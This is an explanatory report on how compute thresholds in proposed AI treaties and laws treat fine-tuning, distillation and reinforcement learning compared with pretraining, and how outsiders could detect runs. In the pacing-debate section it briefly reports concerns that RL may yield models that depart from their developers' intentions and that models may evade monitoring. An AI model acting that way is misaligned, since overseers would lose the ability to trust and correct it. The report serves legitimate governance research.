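# Detecting fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning runs compared with large pretraining runs

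## Training stages and the units in which they are measured

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with text to predict what comes next. Training sets the weights. Training the most capable models, usually called frontier models, takes so many specialised chips for so long that several proposed international agreements would regulate AI by controlling the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. They commonly use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule requires reporting or monitoring, or prohibits the run. The threshold can be a total for the whole run or a processing speed.

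A pretraining run that occupies a huge cluster for months is hard to hide. But developers also improve models after pretraining, and this later work can take anything from a few chip-hours to more computation than pretraining itself. Most of the world's AI chips do ordinary commercial work, which uses the same hardware and much the same arithmetic as training. Whether an outsider could tell these activities apart depends on how each one uses the hardware.

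### What each stage does to the weights

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer starts from random weights and has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, adjusting every weight slightly after each batch. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, this stage took 90–99% of all training computation when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. That made pretraining computation a decent proxy for what a model could do. The proxy has been getting worse because developers now put far more computation into the later stages, collectively called post-training.

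Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest of these stages. It repeats the pretraining procedure on a chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers, and can update all the weights. The arithmetic per token is the same as in pretraining, but there are far fewer tokens.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way to fine-tune. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and adds a correction to it:

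$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here B and A are two thin matrices, γ is a constant, and training changes only B and A. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 17 million entries, but the smallest possible correction to it (rank 1) has only 8,192 trainable entries. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, rank-1 LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trains about 3 million parameters. In the company's experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1. It performed worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset contained more information than the added matrices could store, so it can't replace pretraining.

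Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student's weights change as in any other training, while the teacher only runs inference. Epoch AI therefore counts the computation used to train the teacher, generate its outputs and train the student, and points out that current policies typically count only the student's training.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an update shifts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Each attempt is called a rollout. Producing one takes the same computation as inference, which is running a model to get outputs without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question.

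Few developers publish how long each training stage took. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It reports that the Allen Institute for AI spent about 47 days pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters, including two short stages on selected material and on long documents, and then about 9 days on post-training. The institute had a cluster of 1,024 H100s, the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. The nine days include running each post-training stage several times with different settings. The institute then continued the RL for 21 more days on 224 chips, and the model improved.

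### Inside one training step

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on large clusters, divides each iteration of the training loop into a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update.

In the forward pass, the model takes in text and outputs predictions. Almost all of the work is matrix multiplication, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. Each of these is one floating-point operation (FLOP), the unit used to measure computation, so the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

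The backward pass works out how the prediction error would change if each weight changed a little. It runs through the layers in reverse, and at each layer it needs two matrix products where the forward pass needed one. If a layer takes input A, multiplies it by weights B and outputs C, and L is the error, the products are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = A^T \frac{\partial L}{\partial C} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial C} B^T$$

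The first product determines how to change this layer's weights, and the second carries the error signal back to the previous layer. Each takes as much compute as the original multiplication, so the backward pass takes about 4 FLOP per parameter per token and training as a whole takes about 6. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this rule and explains where it stops working. The rule omits the compute needed to compare every token in a passage with every other token. For a large model, that compute equals the rest only in passages of around 64,000 tokens, but for smaller models it does so in shorter passages.

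Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, says that LoRA needs about 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights, so training can skip calculating gradients for them. That leaves about 4 of the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

The optimiser update then uses the gradients from the backward pass to change the weights. It happens once per batch, and a batch in recent pretraining runs holds roughly 4 to 60 million tokens, so the update is a tiny share of the arithmetic. It takes up much more of the memory, because the usual optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight. With the gradients and a high-precision copy of the weights included, Hugging Face puts the total for training at 16 bytes per parameter, compared with 2 bytes for the weights alone in the 16-bit format common for inference. A model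 with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes to train and 140 to run. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so training needs at least fourteen chips and inference at least two. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass.

Inference runs only the forward pass, so it needs no gradients or optimiser memory and takes a third as much arithmetic per token as training the same model. An outside observer might hope to detect these differences, but LoRA shrinks the difference in memory. Thinking Machines Lab notes that LoRA needs only slightly more chips than inference, while full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many as inference.

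### From chips and days to FLOP

An inspector who can count chips and read a calendar can estimate how much computation took place:

$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak rate} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{seconds}$$

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe both this method and a second one, which calculates the number of operations from the model's size and data. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, uses both.

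An H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a workload achieves, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run training job. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds).

The peak rate needs care because it depends on sparsity and number format. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in 16-bit formats, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros. The company's datasheet halves it for ordinary dense arithmetic, so using the advertised figure would double every estimate. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers does double the rate, so an inspector who doesn't know the number format can be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database says that most frontier training runs now seem to use 8-bit numbers.

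Utilisation is harder to determine because it isn't in a chip's specifications and depends on how long the chip waits for memory, for other chips, and for crashed jobs to restart. Epoch AI estimates around 30–50% for large distributed training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. They assumed only 5–20% for RL because it consists largely of inference, which uses the arithmetic units less fully. The article's appendix gives 1–10% for RL, which suggests these estimates are rough. Utilisation also depends on which operations are counted. To save memory, many training programs discard intermediate results and recompute them in the backward pass. The standard measure, model FLOP utilisation, excludes these extra operations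 even though the chip performs them.

Still, the two methods agree well enough when the training details are public. The main pretraining phase of Olmo 3 covered 5.5 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a 32-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ettinger and colleagues trained it for 9.5 days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 chip-days, which at the full 16-bit peak would have been 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The implied utilisation, including time lost to crashes and restarts, is about 30%, at the low end of the normal range.

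Clusters contain different chips, so comparing them requires a common unit. A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate in dense 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

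### From chips to power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts. The server around it also has processors, memory and networking, and the building has cooling and electrical losses. For its model database Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the server, a ratio taken from Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 machine, and by 1.08 for the building, a 2025 value based mainly on Google's disclosures:

$$700\ \text{W} \times 1.82 \times 1.08 \approx 1.4\ \text{kW per H100}$$

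That is somewhat low for a whole facility, because the building multiplier reflects an efficient operator's average over time and the formula has no separate term for equipment between servers. For newer Nvidia systems at full load, Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 1.53 for the server, 1.14 for the other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building, or 2.44 in total. *AI Chip Sales* uses a rough factor of two, which again gives 1.4 kW for an H100.

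Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. Such a facility would run only about 7,000 actual H100s, since the server alone draws nearly 1.3 kW per chip. The 1 kW figure suits newer chips better because they do more arithmetic per watt.

Power is the rate of energy use, so a site's total energy use is its power added up over time. Multiplying the site's maximum power by the number of days gives an upper limit on its energy use rather than an estimate, because facilities rarely run at full capacity. Epoch AI finds that AI data centres typically average 60–80% of theirs.

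### How much work, and what kind

That leaves four quantities for comparing runs, which don't all rank them the same way: computation, number of chips, power or energy, and duration. The table applies the conversions above to the two Olmo 3 runs, assuming that every chip was an H100 drawing 1.4 kW throughout and using Denain and Wu's figure of 5–20% for RL utilisation.

| | Main pretraining phase | Later RL run |
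|---|---|---|
| Chips | 512, then 1,024 | 224 |
| Duration | 44.5 days | 21 days |
| Power | 0.7 MW, then 1.4 MW | 0.3 MW |
| Energy | 1.4 GWh | 0.16 GWh |
| Computation | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2–8 × 10²² FLOP |

The RL run used about a ninth as much energy as the pretraining phase, but only somewhere between a thirteenth and a fiftieth as much computation, because its chips spent so much of their time below their peak rate. RL therefore counts for less under a rule written in FLOP than under one written in chip-days or megawatt-hours.

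All four quantities measure how much work a group of chips did. A verifier (the outside party checking that an operator keeps the rules) can also ask what kind of work it was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats measuring the amount (compute accounting) and identifying the kind (workload classification) as separate tasks, and a verifier can succeed at one while failing at the other. For example, 10,000 H100s running for a month at 40% utilisation do about 10²⁵ FLOP, whether they are pretraining a new model or running a chatbot for a few million people. Conversely, a verifier might be certain that a server is training something without knowing whether the job is a hospital adapting a model to its records or one small part of a much larger run.

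Training and inference may also be getting harder to tell apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that classification can currently separate them by their computational signatures, but only while those signatures stay distinct. RL is the obvious concern because it is a form of training that spends much of its time doing inference.

A verifier also cannot assume that a frontier developer's chips are mostly used for the runs a rule covers. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Businesses, universities and hospitals also fine-tune or run models, and no serious proposal would stop them. A verifier has to detect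 the runs that break the rules while allowing all this other work to continue on the same chips and often in the same buildings.

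## Where proposed rules draw the line between permitted and prohibited runs

Verifiers need a definition of a prohibited run before they can look for one. Nearly every law and treaty proposal so far defines it with a compute threshold in FLOP, and most of those thresholds suit pretraining. Few rules set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, distillation or RL, so whether a rule covers such a run often depends on how it counts compute.

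### Four treaty proposals with numbers

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Four focus on verification methods and do not specify a threshold. The other four give numerical thresholds: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

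| | MIRI | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Licence or monitoring above | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ban on post-training above | 10²³ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Ban on speeds above | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Licence or monitoring of clusters above | 16 H100s | – | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

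The compute thresholds in the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and only MIRI's proposal would ban post-training above a stated amount. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any modification that makes a model more capable, however little computation it takes. In principle, this would cover a fine-tuning job of a few chip-hours. But a verifier can't detect an increase in capability by monitoring chips, so someone would have to test the model before and after the modification.

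The dashes don't necessarily mean that post-training is unrestricted, since a cap on a model's total computation might include it. A cap on speed applies to pretraining and post-training alike. At the H100's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁹ FLOP per second is about 10,000 chips, whether they are pretraining a model or running RL on it. However, a speed cap can't stop a smaller cluster from running for longer.

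### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both the size of training runs and research into better algorithms. Its main limits on computation are these:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
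- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to post-train a model, including one that predates the agreement.
- Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must declare it, get approval in advance and accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility (a later version adds a limit on memory).

People could keep using existing models, even ones trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement also allows for exceptions, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

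At 40% utilisation, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1,000 H100s running for a month, 10²³ takes 100, and 10²² takes ten. The main pretraining phase of Olmo 3 used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the proposed limit for new models, and its later RL run would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a new model of either size would be prohibited.

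MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement sets its limits by computation. MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late. A developer can estimate the computation in advance, and an outsider can check it.

The limit is low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It doesn't consider today's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense, but thinks they may be close to some dangerous capabilities.

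Algorithms also keep improving. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects the recent pace is faster. At the threefold rate, if the agreement took effect two years after drafting, a model trained at the limit would be as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of drafting, which is more than either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B used.

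MIRI says the world "would be taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence, and it expects negotiators to revise the numbers. It also acknowledges that researchers understand much less about how computation affects capability in post-training than in pretraining. In the essay, MIRI argues for 10²⁴ at length but does not separately derive 10²³, the figure that matters most for fine-tuning and RL.

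The cluster limit is poorly matched to the post-training limit. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest group of chips legally allowed outside a monitored facility, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. This assumes the chips run at their full 16-bit peak, or half their 8-bit peak. At that rate, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so efficient fine-tuning could break the post-training rule within a few months. RL probably couldn't do so that quickly because it uses the chips less efficiently. At 10% of the 16-bit peak, reaching 10²³ FLOP would take two years. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters this small anyway.

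### What European and American law counts

Existing laws have used compute thresholds to decide which developers must give the government information or do safety work, rather than to prohibit training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks, but may continue training.

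Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission called the one-third rule indicative and expected few modifications to reach it at first. When a modification does reach it, the company's duties as a general-purpose provider cover only the modification.

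Under the European Commission's rule, a company that modifies a model is treated as its provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For gpt-oss-120B, a third is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 17 times MIRI's post-training limit. The gap is wider for larger models, because the European allowance grows with the original model's training computation while MIRI's limit is fixed. A growing allowance makes some sense for assigning legal responsibility, since a huge model with a small change is still mostly someone else's work, but it makes much less sense as a safety limit, because the most capable models would have the largest allowances.

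In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order had no separate threshold for modifying an existing model. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

### What goes into the total

If a company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP and later gives it 8 × 10²² FLOP of RL, each run is under MIRI's limit for its type, but the total of 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP is over the limit for a new model. A rule therefore has to specify whether later runs add to the base model's total, and for how long. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts all the compute a developer uses to improve a model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data (training text written by another model).

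Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), examine techniques that raise capability while saving training computation. Besides fine-tuning, they discuss reusing an existing model as the starting point for a new one and expanding a small trained model into a larger one. In either case the new run needs less computation because much of the learning took place in earlier training. A rule that counts only the new run therefore understates the computation used to produce the model, but to count the earlier training as well, the developer needs a record of computation that may have taken place years earlier at another company.

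Distillation makes the choice starker. Say a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens written by a teacher with 200 billion parameters, which had itself learned from 15 trillion tokens. Using 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for generating text, the possible totals are:

| What the rule counts | Total | Under MIRI's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed |
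| Also generating the text | 4.5 × 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Also training the teacher | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Prohibited |

The narrowest count leaves out nearly all the computation behind the student's abilities, including most of what the developer used for this project. Under the broadest count, the rule would prohibit almost any small model that learned from a large one, including many that give no reason for concern. Counting the computation used to generate the text seems a sensible compromise and follows the wording of the EU's preamble, but the student's developer may not know that amount if they bought the text or collected it from the internet.

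Rules for RL must similarly specify whether to count rollouts, which are inference done only for training. By the same arithmetic, a rule that excluded them would miss about a quarter of the computation if the developer trained on every rollout, and more if the developer discarded some.

### Whether computation still tracks capability

The case for counting FLOP rests on scaling laws, which let a developer predict from the size of a pretraining run how well the resulting model will predict text. If models that predict text better are also better at dangerous tasks, a regulator can tell roughly what a run will produce before it starts. MIRI accepts that there are weaknesses in this argument. It is notoriously difficult to infer how well a model will do real tasks from its error in predicting text, and scaling laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same, which they currently don't.

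Critics, including Epoch AI, add that the growth of post-training has weakened the connection between training compute and risk. A FLOP of post-training may add far more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. If so, no single compute total will rank models by how dangerous they are, even if it includes post-training. How serious this problem is depends on what small runs can achieve.

Recent evidence weakens a further argument some critics made in early 2025, that the era of pretraining was ending because leading companies were reportedly struggling to get more out of it. OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms may account for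 some of the change, so it doesn't prove that larger runs helped, but a rule that limited pretraining would still limit something important.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make a more modest case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They treat computation as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments then determine what the developer must do. On this view, a threshold can be useful even if it is a fairly poor measure of danger, because the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some paperwork and testing. Dangerous models below the line remain a problem because the filter misses them.

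This defence works for the EU's rules but only partly for a treaty that bans training. A ban prohibits any run above the line without further assessment, and MIRI wants to stop dangerous models before they exist, so it can't wait to evaluate them either. MIRI relies instead on setting the line low and restricting research. Monitors of runs above 10²² FLOP would probably check the algorithms used against a list of those that predate the agreement and flag anything newer. If that worked, the capability obtainable from 10²⁴ FLOP would rise more slowly. The FLOP limit therefore depends on controlling research as well as compute, and an undetected improvement in post-training methods would weaken it even if every chip were accounted for.

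Regulators can also lower the line as methods improve, but smaller runs are harder to detect. MIRI notes that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips. A lower line also covers more ordinary work. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs about a million dollars, so a run at its monitoring line would cost around $10,000. Hobbyists would rarely spend that much, but a university department or a hospital easily could, and would then need permission from an international body.

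### The pacing debate of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in November 2026 that the company had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

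A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and chips to post-train them. Another thought a whistleblower would expose such a pause. Neither had evidence, but the first reader's question is fair, because a company running RL on 10,000 H100s for six weeks at 10% utilisation would do about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 36 times MIRI's post-training limit, without pretraining anything. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). But he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international deal such as MIRI's.

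OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had meanwhile proposed limiting a property of the model instead of the computation behind it. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level of text prediction, along with other measurements, until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which for a text of N tokens is

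$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Better models have lower values. A cap on loss has one clear advantage over a cap on FLOP: it takes account of better algorithms and data, because a developer who finds a cheaper way to the same loss reaches the limit just the same.

Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Each token is then easier to predict, which lowers the average per token without making the model any better. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix this. Developers who deliberately make the number worse without weakening the model are a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) think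 auditors would catch crude attempts but might disagree over what counts as gaming.

A more basic objection is that pretraining loss does not measure the effect of RL, which comes later, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, with much of the gain coming from RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

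Kaplan also expects that if a cap stops companies from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments (the tasks and graders that the model practises on) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

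Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. The study took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress would have continued (95% confidence interval 35–75%).

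That figure could be too high or too low. Companies under a cap would move people and chips into post-training, which might make it improve faster than it did in the sample. But some open-weight developers may have distilled from stronger models whose own pretraining was still improving, and a cap would cut off that source of progress. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to closed frontier models.

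Larsen and colleagues still support the cap on loss because slowing some progress is better than slowing none, and later amendments could cover the rest. They also think existing pretrained models may already be capable enough that post-training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the cap would provide little extra time unless the amendments came quickly.

One alternative is to limit all the computation that goes into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computation between customers, safety work and capabilities research, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that capabilities research get no more than a fixed share, such as 15%. A company would gain nothing under this rule by moving chips from pretraining to RL. But the auditor would have to know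 what every large group of chips was for, and inference for a customer can look just like inference for an RL rollout. Sometimes the same inference serves both purposes, as in the paper's example disclosure, where the company also trains on a small part of its customer traffic.

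## How large a frontier pretraining run is and what outsiders can see of it

### The sites

The largest AI data centre in operation is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power, the capacity to supply the computing hardware alone, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20–50% to IT power. Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns in Memphis, has about 946 megawatts of IT power, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

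Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the construction of one such site through satellite images and company filings. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025. By early September, 121 air-cooled chillers stood outside, enough for about 200 megawatts. By mid-October, a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors was probably running. The company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to get electricity quickly. By June 2026, the site had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, at an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion.

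Eight months from cleared land to a working cluster is unusually fast. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in Epoch AI's database. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the land clearing at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025, 20 months later. Outsiders who watch construction therefore usually get a year or more of warning before a new site can train anything, but no such warning of a new run at an existing site.

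Land area is a poor guide to computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a 100-megawatt project at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates covering 100,000 square metres, while Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10 megawatts fits in about 2,000 square metres, or five times as much power per square metre. Cooling equipment is a better guide because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the machines that remove it usually stand outdoors.

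### How long a run would occupy them

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, an xAI model released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate does not separate pretraining from RL. When xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, opened in September 2024, it had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. With that many H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak, a run of this size would take

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{100{,}000 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4} \approx 1.26 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 146\ \text{days}$$

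At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the run would draw 140 megawatts and use about 490 gigawatt-hours, roughly 350 times as much energy as the main pretraining phase of Olmo 3. Using 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would halve both the time and the energy.

The newest models are probably larger. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is an informed guess, but if it's right, the run would take 100,000 H100s just over a year.

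Today's sites are also much larger. The table applies the same 40% utilisation to all the chips at Colossus 2, Horinger and a Google campus in Nebraska. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives the capacity of the Nebraska campus.

| Site | H100-equivalents | IT power | IT power per H100-equivalent | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.9 kW | 13 days |
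| Google Omaha | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.2 kW | 73 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW | 180 days |

A run that would have taken all of Colossus 1 five months in 2024 would now take all of Colossus 2 less than two weeks, or a tenth of the site a little over four months. The treaty thresholds are far smaller. Colossus 2 could in theory do 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI would allow for a new model, in 38 minutes. Nobody would split such a small job across a million chips, but a developer could easily run it on a small part of the site alongside other work.

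Runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training times, and notes that if this trend ends, developers could build clusters faster or spread a run over several of them. If they spread it out, outsiders could not tell the run's size from any single site.

### Finding a site and measuring it

The idea of enforcing rules on training through hardware goes back largely to Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit proposed tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect a large number unnoticed, and requiring developers to keep training records that inspectors could check. Koopmanschap and Barten still rely on both, using chip tracking to establish where the computing capacity is and reruns of declared work to establish what it was used for.

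Without the operator's cooperation, outsiders can learn much more about where computing capacity is than about what it was used for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews five methods that a government can use on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The paper calls these "national technical means", a term from arms control.

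Satellite images are the most developed of the five. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Analysts then count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size and its fans, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products:

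$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Omaha building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives it a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The amount of water the towers can handle, according to a permit document, implies almost exactly the same capacity.

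Most estimates are less precise than that. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and it tuned its model on sites where it had other evidence to compare. It once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

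A site's computing capacity also depends on how efficiently its chips use power. A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing capacity as a megawatt at Horinger, where Huawei uses its own less efficient chips. Epoch AI often has to infer the chip type from the site's owner and what that company was acquiring about three months earlier. Newer chips can also raise a site's capacity much faster than its power. Epoch AI projects that capacity at Omaha will grow more than fourfold by 2028 while power grows by two thirds. Satellite images would show very little change if chips were swapped inside an existing hall.

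Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or another database, and estimates that it has found sites with 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30–79%). It concentrates on large, recent sites, so a determined search might find more. But the Federation of American Scientists says visible-light images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings look too generic.

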